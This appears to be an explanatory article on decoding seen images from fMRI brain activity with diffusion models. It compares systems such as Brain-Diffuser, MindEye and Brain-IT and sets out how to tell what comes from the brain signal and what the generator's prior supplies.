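# Diffusion-based image reconstruction from brain activity, and how to tell brain signal from generative prior

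## What it means to reconstruct an image from brain activity

Visual image reconstruction is the attempt to turn a recording of a person's brain activity into a picture of what that person was looking at. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery. For years the results were crude, such as letters on a coarse grid, blurred film clips, and blobs with roughly the right outline. The pictures began to look like photographs in late 2022, when research groups started passing the brain signal through pretrained diffusion models, the image generators that also make pictures from written prompts.

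In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) argue that much of what the new pictures show comes from the image generator, helped by test photographs that closely resemble the training photographs. They call a reconstruction "spurious" if it looks convincing but its details come from something other than the brain signal. Judging whether a picture is spurious requires knowing what goes into it and at which stage.

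### What the scanner records

fMRI does not measure the firing of nerve cells. When a region of the brain works harder, more blood flows to it, the oxygen level of the blood there changes, and the scanner picks up that change. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on fMRI-based Brain Decoding for Reconstructing Multimodal Stimuli*, describe the result as an indirect signal with good spatial detail and poor timing: the blood response takes seconds, while a glance takes a fraction of one. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue typically about two millimetres on a side, and returns one number per voxel every second or two. For the purposes of decoding, then, a person looking at a photograph of a giraffe is a list of some thousands of noisy numbers.

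A training set pairs pictures with the voxel patterns they evoked. To collect one, researchers scan a volunteer for many hours, over weeks or months, while the volunteer looks at one picture after another. They then fit a model that relates the patterns to the pictures and test it on scans from pictures they held back. They usually fit a separate model for each person, because the fine pattern of responses differs from brain to brain. Scanning is slow and expensive, so a training set contains some thousands of pictures, a tiny fraction of those that could exist. The main difficulty is reconstructing pictures unlike any the model was fitted on.

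### Classifying, identifying, reconstructing

The simplest kind of brain decoding is classification. A classifier assigns brain activity to one of several categories fixed in advance, such as faces and houses, and it needs brain data for every category. If the person sees a teapot, a classifier limited to those two categories will still label it "face" or "house".

Identification is a harder task, in which the decoder must work out which photograph from a known set a person saw. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues scanned two of the paper's authors looking at 1,750 photographs. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a receptive-field model, an equation that predicts the voxel's response from the location, fineness and orientation of detail in the picture. They then scanned the same two people looking at 120 new photographs, predicted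 the voxel pattern each photograph would evoke, and chose for each scan the photograph whose predicted pattern matched best. The choice was right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Those figures come from scans averaged over 13 showings of each picture. With a single showing, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%, because a single scan is much noisier than the average.

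fMRI carries a good deal of information about particular pictures, well beyond their category. The critics of diffusion-based reconstruction accept this, and their own method depends on it. But an identification experiment always includes the correct image in a list of candidates, and reconstruction has no such list. According to Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, the word "reconstruction" implies that a method can output arbitrary images, including ones far from anything in the training set. Correctly predicting content of a kind that was absent from the training data is called zero-shot prediction.

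The cleanest early demonstration used very plain pictures. Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, worked with a grid of 10×10 patches, each of them either a flickering checkerboard or blank. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about a million million million million million. They showed two people 440 random patterns, once each, for six seconds. From the scans they fitted a set of small decoders, each of which predicted the contrast in one tile of the grid (a single patch, a pair or a block of four) from a weighted sum of voxels in V1 and V2, the first stages of the visual cortex. To get a whole picture they added the tiles up:

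reconstructed image = Σₘ λₘ · Cₘ(r) · φₘ

Here φₘ is the m-th tile, Cₘ(r) is its contrast predicted from the fMRI signals r, and λₘ is a weight that corrects for overlap between tiles. They tested the method on five letters and five geometric shapes. The reconstructions correlated with the true patterns at 0.68 for one person and 0.62 for the other, and most are easy to recognise.

This result is persuasive because the training set was visual noise. Nothing in it looked like a letter, and Miyawaki and colleagues gave the method no expectation that letters were likelier than any other arrangement of patches. A reconstructed "n" therefore almost certainly came from the scan. The method needs so few examples because it is compositional, meaning that it learns small pieces whose combinations cover the whole space of patterns. This design also limits its output to 10×10 patterns of contrast.

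### Why a prior is legitimate

A photograph has far more pixels than a scan has useful voxels, and its pixels are not independent on/off patches. Many different photographs fit the same scan about equally well, so something besides the scan has to choose among them. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule:

p(image | brain) ∝ p(brain | image) × p(image)

The left side is the probability of each possible image given the recorded activity, which is the quantity we want. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, or how probable this activity would be if the person were looking at that image. Models like the receptive-field equations of Kay and colleagues supply it. The second factor, p(image), is the prior, which is the probability of the image before anyone has looked at the scan. Random static has a prior close to zero, much lower than that of a street with cars.

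Suppose a scan fits a picture of a kite three times as well as a picture of a parachute, but the prior makes the parachute ten times as probable as the kite. Multiplying the two favours the parachute by ten to three. If the prior reflects what people actually look at, choosing images this way will produce fewer errors over many scans than going by the scan alone. But if the scan contains no information, the likelihood is the same for every image, and the best guess depends only on the prior. With a good prior, that guess is still a sharp, plausible photograph.

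Early researchers stated their priors openly. In *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009) combined a prior with two models, one of how early visual areas respond to an image's structure and one of how areas further forward respond to its content. They tested three priors: a flat prior, which treats all images alike, one that favours images built from a few edge-like elements, and one made of real photographs. They reported that the choice of prior substantially affected reconstruction quality. With the photographic prior, the decoder picked the most probable image from the prior set, so the output was always an existing photograph, as described in *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* (Schoenmakers, Güçlü and colleagues, 2015).

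Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues (2011), in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, did something similar with film. They scanned three people watching 7,200 seconds of training footage and fitted models that predict brain activity from the shapes, edges and motion on screen. According to Oxford University Press' *Reconstructing Brain Activity*, they then gathered about 18 million seconds of video at random, predicted the brain activity each clip would evoke, and averaged the 100 clips whose predictions came closest to the activity recorded during a new film. This blurry average is the reconstruction. The prior here is the video library, so anyone who suspects that a face in the result came from the library can check the clips.

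Schoenmakers and colleagues reconstructed characters using a prior with a separate component for each character category. Activity from higher visual areas could determine the category, and the matching component then constrained the reconstruction. Diffusion systems later did something similar with captions on a larger scale. Using a prior is therefore not in itself an objection to diffusion systems, but their priors are stronger and harder to inspect.

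### Latent features and the generator

Current systems use voxels to predict an image's latent features, or embedding, rather than its pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. A network that has learned to recognise objects produces one such list per layer for each photograph. The early layers represent edges and textures, and the late ones represent something closer to object identity. Brain activity predicts many of these numbers better than it predicts raw pixel values, and pictures with similar lists tend to be similar.

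The most important embedding here comes from CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining), a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for pictures and one for text. OpenAI trained them on a vast number of captioned pictures to place each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. As a result, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the words "a dog on a beach" have similar embeddings. Captions rarely specify where the dog is in the frame or which way it faces, so this training does little to make the embedding preserve those details.

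A diffusion model turns noise into pictures. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real images until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove some of it in each pass, until the result could pass for one of the training images. An embedding, such as one computed from a caption, can guide every pass. Because the starting noise is random, the same embedding gives a different picture each time. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", each picture shows a dog on a beach, but the breed, pose and weather may change.

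Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers and can expand the array again. The model denoises the small array, then expands it into pixels. Numbers predicted from a brain scan can go in two places: the small array, which holds rough layout and colour, and the embedding that steers the denoising.

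Shirakawa and colleagues divide a reconstruction system into a translator, latent features and a generator. The translator predicts the latent features from brain activity, often by linear regression, which computes each feature as a weighted sum of voxel values, with weights fitted on the training pairs. The generator turns the predicted features into a picture. Miyawaki's method fits this scheme, with tile contrasts as the latent features and addition as the generator. Some systems map voxels to pixels with a single network, but Kamitani and colleagues argue that the division still helps locate what goes wrong in them.

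The scheme is useful mainly because information from the brain can reach the final picture only through the translated features. The generator was pretrained on pictures and captions, without any brain data, so any detail in the final picture that those features do not determine came from the generator.

In a diffusion system, the prior p(image) is implicit. Most of it is in the generator's weights, which reflect a collection of images too large for anyone to look through. Some of it is in the translator, because a regression fitted to a few thousand pictures tends to predict features like the ones those pictures had.

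Before diffusion models arrived, *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a prior of this kind changes the result. Its method starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until its features in VGG19, a recognition network, match the features translated from the scan. The researchers ran this on the same scans twice, once adjusting the pixels directly and once with an added network that restricts the output to natural-looking images. They scored each reconstruction by pairwise identification, which tests whether it is closer to its true image than to one other image, so chance is 50%. Human raters matched the reconstructions correctly 97.0% of the time with the prior and 96.0% without it. On a pixel-by-pixel comparison, accuracy was slightly lower with the prior, at 76.1% against 79.7%. The prior supplied eyes, faces and textures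 that made the pictures look much more like photographs, but it added almost nothing to how well they could be told apart.

### The two datasets

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from two collections of scans.

| | Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) | Deeprecon |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 3 |
| Scanner | 7 tesla, 1.8 mm voxels | 3 tesla, 2 mm voxels |
| Source of photographs | COCO | ImageNet |
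| Training pictures per person | up to 9,000, shown up to three times | 1,200, shown five times |
| Test pictures | up to 1,000 photographs from the same pool, shown up to three times | 50 photographs from other categories (24 showings), 40 coloured shapes (20 showings), 10 letters (12 showings) |

Allen, Naselaris and Kay (2022), in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, built NSD as a general resource for vision research. They screened 14 volunteers and kept the eight with the best data. Each came back for 30 to 40 sessions over about a year and reported whether they had seen each picture before. The stronger 7T magnet gives a cleaner signal. The pictures come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with captions and labelled objects. The team prepared 73,000 pictures, of which the eight participants together saw 70,566.

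Allen and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the whole pool for every participant to see, so that researchers could compare brains. Reconstruction studies later adopted these shared pictures as their test set. The team had searched the pool for near-duplicates and replaced one picture in each of the 38 pairs it found, but because the draw was random, the test pictures are still of the same kinds as the training pictures. The pool covers 80 object categories, and with a few exceptions each participant saw every category in at least 100 pictures. This is a legitimate and common way to split data in machine learning, but it means that NSD in its usual form cannot test zero-shot prediction of new kinds of content.

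For Deeprecon, at the other extreme, Shen and colleagues scanned three people as they viewed photographs from Horikawa and Kamitani's *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* (2017). The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Eight pictures from each of 150 categories were used for training, and one from each of 50 other categories for testing. Shen and colleagues also added pictures that don't look like photographs, for testing only: five simple shapes in eight colours each, and ten black letters.

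Comparisons between NSD and Deeprecon need caution for two reasons. The group at Kyoto University and the ATR laboratories that created Deeprecon, the harder test, also developed the VGG19 method and wrote the critique of diffusion systems. The datasets also differ in much more than the overlap between training and test pictures. A method that does well on NSD may do badly on Deeprecon because the categories are new, because 1,200 training pictures are too few for it, or because the scanner was weaker.

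The 50 test categories are new to the translator, but not necessarily to the whole system. VGG19 was trained on ImageNet, and Shirakawa and colleagues point out that the internet data used to train CLIP and the diffusion models probably include COCO.

### Resemblance and its cause

A reconstruction that looks like a photograph invites a quick inference: it looks real, so the method must have captured what the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues explain why this used to be a sensible way to reason. Let R mean that the output looks realistic and T that it is true to what the person saw. Then

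Pr(T | R) = Pr(R | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(R)

Suppose that a tenth of all outputs are true to what the person saw, that these always look realistic, and that an eighth of all outputs look realistic. The probability that a realistic output is true to what the person saw is then four in five. If a diffusion model is added at the end of the system so that every output looks realistic, and the translator is left unchanged, that probability drops to one in ten, the same as before seeing the output.

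Apart from realism, there are two claims about a reconstruction that people easily confuse. The first is that the image resembles what the person saw. The second is that the resemblance comes from the brain signal, so that if the person had looked at something else, the image would have differed accordingly.

A reconstruction can resemble the original image even when little of it came from the brain scan, and the reverse is also possible. If someone looks at a photograph of a surfer, the translator might get only the word "surfing" from the scan. The generator would still draw a breaking wave, a board and a crouching figure with outstretched arms, because photographs of surfing usually look like that, and the result might match the original down to the pose. Shen and colleagues' work includes examples of the opposite case. Their reconstructions often had light and dark reversed, as in their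 pictures of stained glass. They suspect that fMRI signals, even from early visual areas, carry little information about absolute brightness. The reversal made the pictures look less like the originals, but much of the shape in them still came from the scan.

Comparing a reconstruction with the original, however carefully, can test only the first claim. Testing the second requires changing the brain signal or the choice of pictures and seeing what happens to the output.

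## How a brain scan is passed through a diffusion model

In most of the disputed diffusion systems, the translator uses the voxels to predict a rough picture, with blurred patches of light and colour in about the right places, and an embedding that represents what the picture is of. The diffusion model starts from the rough picture and adds detail, guided by the embedding. The rough picture provides what researchers call structural (or low-level) guidance, and the embedding provides semantic (or high-level) guidance.

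A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise, so starting it from a picture takes an extra step. The system compresses the rough picture into the small array on which a latent diffusion model works, and mixes in some noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the compressed picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps, t, increases. The model then removes the noise. As t increases, less of the rough picture survives, so the model goes from only touching it up to filling in almost everything except the broad layout. Whoever builds the system chooses t, and so controls how much the rough picture can determine the final one.

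### Stable Diffusion and linear regression

In November 2022, Takagi and Nishimoto (2022), in *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, showed that this could work with very little machinery. They used Stable Diffusion as released and did not train or fine-tune any deep network. All they fitted was a set of linear weights for each of four people in NSD, by ridge regression. If each row of X is a voxel pattern and each row of Z holds the features of the picture that evoked it, ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise

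‖Z − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error on the training set. The second penalises large weights, which stops the model from fitting the noise in thousands of voxels. The penalty also creates the translator's share of the prior, because it keeps a feature's predicted value close to its average over the training pictures when the voxels carry little information about that feature.

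Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure has four steps:

1. From early visual areas, predict the small array into which Stable Diffusion would compress the photograph, and expand it into a blurry picture.
2. Compress that picture again and add noise, going 80% of the way to pure noise on a 50-step schedule.
3. From higher visual areas, predict the features that Stable Diffusion's text network would compute from a caption of the photograph.
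4. Remove the noise under the guidance of those text features, and expand the result into a full-size picture.

The regression learns to predict the embeddings of the COCO captions, and the predicted embeddings go directly into the denoiser, so the system never writes a caption.

The predictions of individual features were weak. Averaged over features, the correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.15 to 0.24 for the compressed array, depending on the person, and from 0.30 to 0.34 for the text. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about a tenth of a feature's variation. Thousands of weak predictions can together separate one photograph from another quite well, but they still leave much of the picture undetermined. The output looks equally finished regardless of how much they determine.

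Takagi and Nishimoto also tried a cruder target than the photograph for the rough picture. They used a map that labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, so a dog becomes a flat patch labeled "dog". The final pictures were about as easy to match to their originals as before, slightly better on content and slightly worse on appearance. They call the result exploratory, but it suggests that much of what the rough picture contributed was the position and outline of the main objects.

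Takagi and Nishimoto soon added more decoded inputs, as described in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (2023). Their project page shows that these are decoded text, a picture from an older type of image generator, and a decoded depth map. The page also shows three randomly chosen outputs for each method, each generated from different starting noise. This is useful because differences among a method's three outputs cannot have come from the scan.

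### One photograph in Brain-Diffuser

In *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*, Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) kept ridge regression but used it to predict richer targets. Their system, Brain-Diffuser, uses three pretrained networks unchanged. A very deep variational autoencoder (VDVAE) supplies the rough picture. CLIP supplies embeddings of the photograph and its caption. Versatile Diffusion, a relative of Stable Diffusion that accepts both kinds of embedding at once, makes the final picture.

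One of their test photographs shows an airliner on a runway, facing right, under a blue sky. It passes through the system as follows.

1. The scanner records the response. For the first of the four people, this comes to 15,724 voxels in the visual areas, averaged over up to three showings. Everything in these numbers comes from the brain or from measurement noise.

2. A ridge regression, fitted on 8,859 other photographs, turns the voxels into 91,168 VDVAE numbers. **Content can enter here** from the training pictures, whose averages fill in wherever the voxels are uninformative.

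3. The VDVAE expands those numbers into a picture of 64×64 pixels. It has 75 layers, running from coarse to fine, and the regression predicts only the first 31. The network draws the other 44 from its own prior, which it learned from ImageNet photographs. **Content can enter here** as fine detail that fits the coarse layers but that the scan did not specify. Ozcelik and VanRullen found that predicting more layers made little difference to the result.

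4. The system enlarges the small picture to 512×512, compresses it for Versatile Diffusion, and adds noise for 37 of 50 steps. **Content can enter here** by chance, because a different draw of noise leads to a different final picture.

5. Two more ridge regressions predict the CLIP embeddings from the same voxels. The image embedding has 257 vectors of 768 numbers each, one for the picture as a whole and 256 for patches of it. The caption embedding has 77 such vectors. **Content can enter here** through the training pictures again, and through the captions, since the regression learns whatever people tended to mention about photographs that evoked similar activity.

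6. Versatile Diffusion removes the noise in 37 steps, giving the image embedding a weight of 0.6 and the caption embedding 0.4. **Most of the visible detail enters here.** The embeddings may specify an airliner, but something has to draw the windows, the engines and the markings on the tarmac, and Versatile Diffusion draws them as they tend to look in the captioned web pictures on which its developers trained it.

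7. The autoencoder expands the result into pixels. **Content can enter here** as the last layer of texture.

The three regressions together predict about 348,000 numbers from fewer than 16,000 voxels, so the predicted features cannot all vary independently. The size of an embedding is therefore a poor indicator of how much the brain signal contributed.

For all four people, the output was an airliner on a runway, facing right, with blue sky behind it. The details of the plane and the texture of the background differed from person to person. The sky and runway are weaker evidence of brain signal than the direction, because photographs of airliners often include them, so they are likely to appear once the system has "airliner" from the scan. Airliners face left about as often as right, so if the generator had picked the direction at random, all four outputs would have been correct only one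 time in sixteen. That is decent evidence for a single photograph, though Ozcelik and VanRullen chose which examples to show. When they left out the caption embedding, the plane no longer appeared in the correct position, which is odd because that embedding is computed from text. They suggest that captions carry some information about layout, such as the number of objects or which way they face.

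They also published failed reconstructions. One has a sea in the background where the original has none, another shows a child in place of a monkey, and in a third, a teddy bear held in front of a child's face became a human face. We can't tell from the picture alone which step produced the sea. The regression may have predicted the features of a beach, or vaguer features that Versatile Diffusion rendered as a beach.

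Another of their experiments replaced recorded brain activity with artificial scans, made by setting every voxel in one brain region to 1 and all the others to 0. They rescaled the features predicted from these scans to a normal size and generated pictures from them. Activating a region that responds to faces produced faces, a region that responds to places produced plausible interiors, and a region that responds to words produced lettering for three of the four people. The regression had clearly learned something real about what these regions do. But the generator also produced detailed scenes from patterns that had not come from any brain, so the detail in a picture alone doesn't show how much information a scan contained.

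Brain-Diffuser reached 91.5% in pairwise identification based on CLIP features, compared with 77.0% for Takagi and Nishimoto's system, on the 982 photographs that all four people viewed. Both systems used ridge regression and the same dataset, so the gain came from the choice of latent features and generator.

### MindEye and MindEye2

Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye*, then replaced the regression with a deep network of 940 million parameters, the core of their MindEye system. They fitted it separately for each person on 24,980 scans. The network did better on held-out photographs than smaller versions did, although one would expect a network that size to memorise so small a dataset.

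MindEye learns partly by contrastive training, the method behind CLIP. The network turns a scan into an embedding p, and the training adjusts it so as to reduce

L = −log [ exp(p·t/τ) / Σₘ exp(p·tₘ/τ) ]

where t is the CLIP embedding of the photograph the person saw, the tₘ are the embeddings of all the photographs in the same training batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The loss is small when the scan's embedding is more similar to its own photograph than to the others. This pushes the network towards whatever distinguishes one picture from another, including two pictures of the same kind, whereas a squared-error regression can do reasonably well by predicting something average. For the first third of training, Scotti and colleagues also blended pairs of scans and required the output to match both photographs in proportion, which stretches a small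 dataset further.

An embedding trained this way points in roughly the right direction but does not lie where real CLIP image embeddings do, so a generator trained on real embeddings works poorly with it. Scotti and colleagues therefore trained a second diffusion model, called a diffusion prior, which starts from noise and, guided by the deep network's output, produces an embedding instead of a picture. It is trained to make these embeddings resemble those of the training photographs. In tests on one person, adding the prior raised pairwise identification with CLIP features from 82.6% to 95.1%, and the pixel correlation between reconstruction and original from 0.119 to 0.206.

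The diffusion prior cannot add information about the photograph that the scan did not contain. It can move a predicted embedding to where the generator can use it, and the rise in pixel correlation suggests that it did. But it is also a generative model trained on NSD pictures, so it fills in what the scan leaves open with what is typical of those pictures. Part of MindEye's generative prior is therefore inside the translator, so a predicted embedding could be rich and realistic because of the prior rather than the scan.

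A separate network predicts the rough picture, using Stable Diffusion's compressed array as its target. MindEye then makes 16 pictures from each scan with Versatile Diffusion and keeps the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the embedding predicted from the brain. The selection is fair because it doesn't use the true photograph. The final pictures reached 94.1% in pairwise identification with CLIP features, and the brain embeddings could also be used to identify the right photograph out of hundreds. Scotti and colleagues note that MindEye is limited to natural scenes like those in COCO, and that other kinds of image would need more brain data and specialised generators.

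MindEye needed up to 40 hours of scanning from each person. Its successor, MindEye2 (2024), reduces this by sharing most of the system between people. A linear step, fitted for each person, maps that person's voxels into a common space, and all later steps are the same for everyone. MindEye2 first trains the system on several NSD participants, then adapts it to a new one. It also replaces MindEye's generator with a version of Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, adapted to take 256 CLIP vectors that each describe a patch of the picture. Finally, the standard Stable Diffusion XL refines the picture to make it look more natural.

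With one hour of data from the new person, MindEye2 scored 79.2% on the CLIP comparison, against 93.0% with the full 40 hours. The generator is the same, so the gain of about 14 points must come from better translation. This is indirect but useful evidence that the brain signal matters to the output. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 79% depended on the details of the new person's scan.

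### Brain-IT

In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) describe the problem much as the critics do. They write that current methods produce pleasing pictures that are often unfaithful to the original in position, colour and sometimes content, and they blame the reliance on generative priors. They therefore try to get more information out of the scan. They developed the system at the Weizmann Institute in Israel and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

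Brain-IT sorts about 40,000 voxels per person into 128 groups by what the voxels respond to rather than where they are. It groups them using descriptions of each voxel learned by an earlier model from the same laboratory, which predicts brain activity from pictures. A group might contain voxels from all eight NSD participants that respond to edges in one part of the view. Brain-IT summarizes each group's activity in a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors exchange information through attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. It then predicts the features of each patch of the picture separately, whereas most earlier systems first compressed the whole scan into one vector.

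The number of groups matters little. Using 8 instead of 128 lowered the CLIP comparison score only from 96.4% to 95.6%. The eight vectors still hold 4,096 numbers in total, so this result does not show that eight facts about the brain are enough to make the picture.

The system then splits into two branches. The semantic branch predicts the same 256 CLIP vectors as MindEye2. After a first round of training on that target, Beliy and colleagues train the translator and the diffusion model together, letting the translator's output drift away from true CLIP embeddings if this helps to produce better pictures. This makes it harder to separate the translator's contribution from the generator's. The generator has now adjusted to NSD's training pictures and to the patterns in the translator's output, and the features passed between the two no longer have to carry the same meaning as CLIP's.

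The structural branch predicts features from several layers of VGG, the family of recognition networks that Shen and colleagues used. It then trains a small, initially untrained network until the picture that network outputs has those features. This technique, called Deep Image Prior, works because such a network produces smooth, coherent shapes more readily than random noise, even though it has not been trained on photographs. The diffusion model starts from the resulting coarse picture with a moderate amount of noise added. A refinement stage like MindEye2's comes last. In one example from Beliy and colleagues, this stage corrects a cat's eyes, a detail added after the predicted features have been used.

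The researchers enlarged the training set with about 120,000 COCO photographs that nobody had viewed in a scanner, and used their earlier model to simulate the scans. The simulated scans add no new brain measurements, but they do teach the translator more about what COCO photographs look like, and the test photographs also come from COCO. The extra pictures had only a modest effect, so they are not a serious reason to discount the results. In an ablation that retrained the model without them, the CLIP comparison fell from 96.4% to 95.2% and pixel correlation from 0.386 to 0.365, still well above MindEye2's 0.322.

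Brain-IT outperformed ten earlier methods on seven of the eight standard measures. Because pairwise scores are now close to their ceiling, Beliy and colleagues added a harder test on one person, which requires picking the true photograph out of 1,000 by its CLIP embedding. Brain-IT's reconstructions passed 39.3% of the time and MindEye2's 23.8%. With one hour of data from a new person, Brain-IT roughly matched MindEye2's results from 40 hours. Even 15 minutes of data, or 450 scans, gave 91.3% on the CLIP comparison for the one person they tested. In these short runs, they adjust only the description of each of the new person's voxels and keep every other weight fixed, so nearly everything the system has learned about pictures comes from other people's sessions.

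The published failures get either the content or the layout right, but not both. Beliy and colleagues trained and tested only on NSD, and they report no run in which shuffled or blank scans replaced the real ones. The paper's best evidence that more of the brain signal reaches the picture is therefore the rise in pixel correlation, because a generator that merely drew better surfers and giraffes would not place them more accurately. However, skies and horizons lie in similar places in many COCO photographs, so a good prior gets some of the layout right without any brain signal.

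### Matching features without a diffusion model

Brain-IT's structural branch closely resembles the older method of Shen and colleagues, which later papers call iCNN . VGG19 has nearly 15 million units across its 19 layers. Shen and colleagues fitted a separate linear model for each one, using at most 500 voxels, and then scaled up the predictions layer by layer to the size that features of real photographs usually have. To make a picture, they search for the image v that minimises

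½ Σₗ βₗ ‖Φₗ(v) − yₗ‖²

where Φₗ(v) is what layer l of VGG19 computes from the image, yₗ is what the scan predicts for that layer, and βₗ keeps any one layer from dominating. In the version with an added natural-image network G, the search runs over that network's inputs and the picture is G(z), so only images that G can produce are possible.

Without G, nothing in the procedure requires the output to look like a photograph. When the predicted features are poor, the picture looks poor too, so a viewer can see that something went wrong. A diffusion model produces a clean-looking picture even from poor features, which hides the failure.

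The main evidence for the method comes from pictures unlike any in its training set. Shen and colleagues fitted the linear models only on photographs, then used them without G to reconstruct coloured shapes and black letters. Human raters matched the reconstructed shapes to the right originals 91.0% of the time and the letters 99.6%. No average of training photographs looks like a letter N, so the strokes must have come from the scan.

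The method still has a prior. VGG19 was trained on ImageNet pictures, which mostly have one object near the centre, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less suited to other kinds of scene. The scores on shapes and letters are also not comparable with Brain-IT's scores on COCO photographs, because Shen and colleagues averaged brain responses over many more showings of each test picture.

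| System | Latent features predicted | Translator | Generator | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | Stable Diffusion's compressed array; caption features | Ridge regression | Stable Diffusion, unaltered | NSD, one person at a time |
| Brain-Diffuser | 31 VDVAE layers; CLIP image and caption embeddings | Ridge regression | VDVAE, then Versatile Diffusion, both unaltered | NSD, one person at a time |
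| MindEye | CLIP image embedding; Stable Diffusion's compressed array | Deep network with contrastive training, plus a diffusion prior | Versatile Diffusion, unaltered | NSD, one person at a time |
| MindEye2 | 256 CLIP patch vectors; rough picture | Linear step per person, then a network shared by all | Adapted Stable Diffusion XL, plus refinement | NSD, several people, then 1 to 40 hours from the target person |
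| Brain-IT | 256 CLIP patch vectors; VGG features | Attention over 128 voxel groups shared by all | Deep Image Prior, then a diffusion model trained jointly with the translator, plus refinement | NSD, eight people, and about 120,000 COCO pictures with simulated scans |
| iCNN | All 19 layers of VGG19 | One sparse linear model per unit | Pixel search, with an optional natural-image network | Deeprecon, one person at a time |

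Some designs feed brain features to the generator more directly. *Seeing Beyond the Brain* (Chen et al., 2023) describes an early example, MinD-Vis, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of fMRI recordings, and its internal representation then guides a latent diffusion model. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng et al., 2026) trains a system end to end from brain to image and examines the attention between the denoiser and the brain features to see which cortical areas influence the picture at each step. The older systems don't provide this view. But without a standard embedding between the scan and the generator, there is nothing to compare with the photograph's true embedding, so it is harder to find the stage at which an error arose.

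### Semantic and structural guidance

Several of these teams tested what each kind of guidance contributes by leaving the other out. In Brain-Diffuser, the rough picture alone had a pixel correlation of 0.358 with the original for the first participant, but scored only 71.1% in the CLIP comparison. With the embeddings alone, the pixel correlation fell to 0.143 and the CLIP score rose to 92.6%. The full system scored 0.305 and 92.5%. Content therefore came almost entirely from the embeddings, and layout mostly from the rough picture.

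The full system's final picture therefore matched the original less closely, pixel by pixel, than its rough picture did. Pixel correlation also fell from the rough picture to the final one in the other systems, from 0.360 to 0.309 in MindEye and from 0.438 to 0.386 in Brain-IT. Blurry pictures have an advantage on this measure because they lack sharp edges that might be in the wrong place, so the drop alone doesn't show that the diffusion model replaced correct information with invention. Still, the step that makes a reconstruction convincing to a viewer lowers its pixel correlation with the original and, in all three systems, its structural similarity (SSIM), the other standard measure that compares the two pictures directly.

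Brain-IT's structural branch performs unusually well without diffusion. In pairwise identification using features from Inception, a recognition network, its coarse pictures scored 95.9%, compared with 97.3% for the complete system and 58.7% for MindEye's coarse pictures. Part of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye may come from building its pictures to match the features of another recognition network, which likely raises their Inception score. On the CLIP comparison, Brain-IT's coarse pictures scored 85.8% and the complete system 96.4%.

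Semantic guidance is more open to the charge of spurious reconstruction than structural guidance, because a generative prior can match an image's content more easily than its structure. If an embedding conveys only "surfing", the generator can still produce a picture that happens to match the original. Structural guidance has to specify which part of the picture is dark and where the surfer is, details the generator could otherwise get right only by luck or because such photographs tend to share a layout.

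The two kinds of guidance overlap, however. A caption embedding contains little information about position, but the 256 patch vectors of a CLIP image embedding contain a good deal. Without any rough picture, Brain-IT's semantic branch reached a pixel correlation of 0.336, higher than the complete MindEye2. Ozcelik and VanRullen found a related pattern in their regression weights. Relative to the rough picture, the caption features drew much more on face, place, body and word areas than on early visual areas, and the image embedding showed the same tendency less strongly. When a paper describes its guidance only as "CLIP features", readers can't tell whether the generator received something close to a caption or something close to a sketch.

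Newer designs take more of their features from the image network's early layers, which preserve structure. *BrainMCLIP* (2025) combines several layers of CLIP's image network, whereas earlier systems relied on the last ones, and matches them to the stages of the visual cortex. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) keeps caption features for content, starts the diffusion from a predicted compressed picture, and constrains structure with features from six layers of CLIP's image network. Shen and colleagues showed the appeal of combining layers in 2019. Reconstructions that used only VGG19's earliest layers were closest to the originals pixel by pixel, but human raters increasingly preferred the pictures as later layers were added.

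## Check whether the test pictures resemble the training pictures

If the translator recovers only the type of scene from a scan, such as "surfing", the generator can still draw a picture that resembles the original. This is easy when the training set contains many surfing photographs, because the regression can output something close to their average features. The system would then draw much the same picture for any other surfing photograph in the test set.

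Identifying the type of scene takes very little brain signal. If a dataset had 40 equally common types, picking the right one would take log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information, or five to six yes/no answers. Picking the right photograph out of NSD's usual 982 test photographs takes 9.9 bits. A system that gets only the scene type from the scan and leaves the rest to the generator can still produce many convincing examples.

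Anyone can check for this problem without a scanner, because it only involves comparing two sets of pictures.
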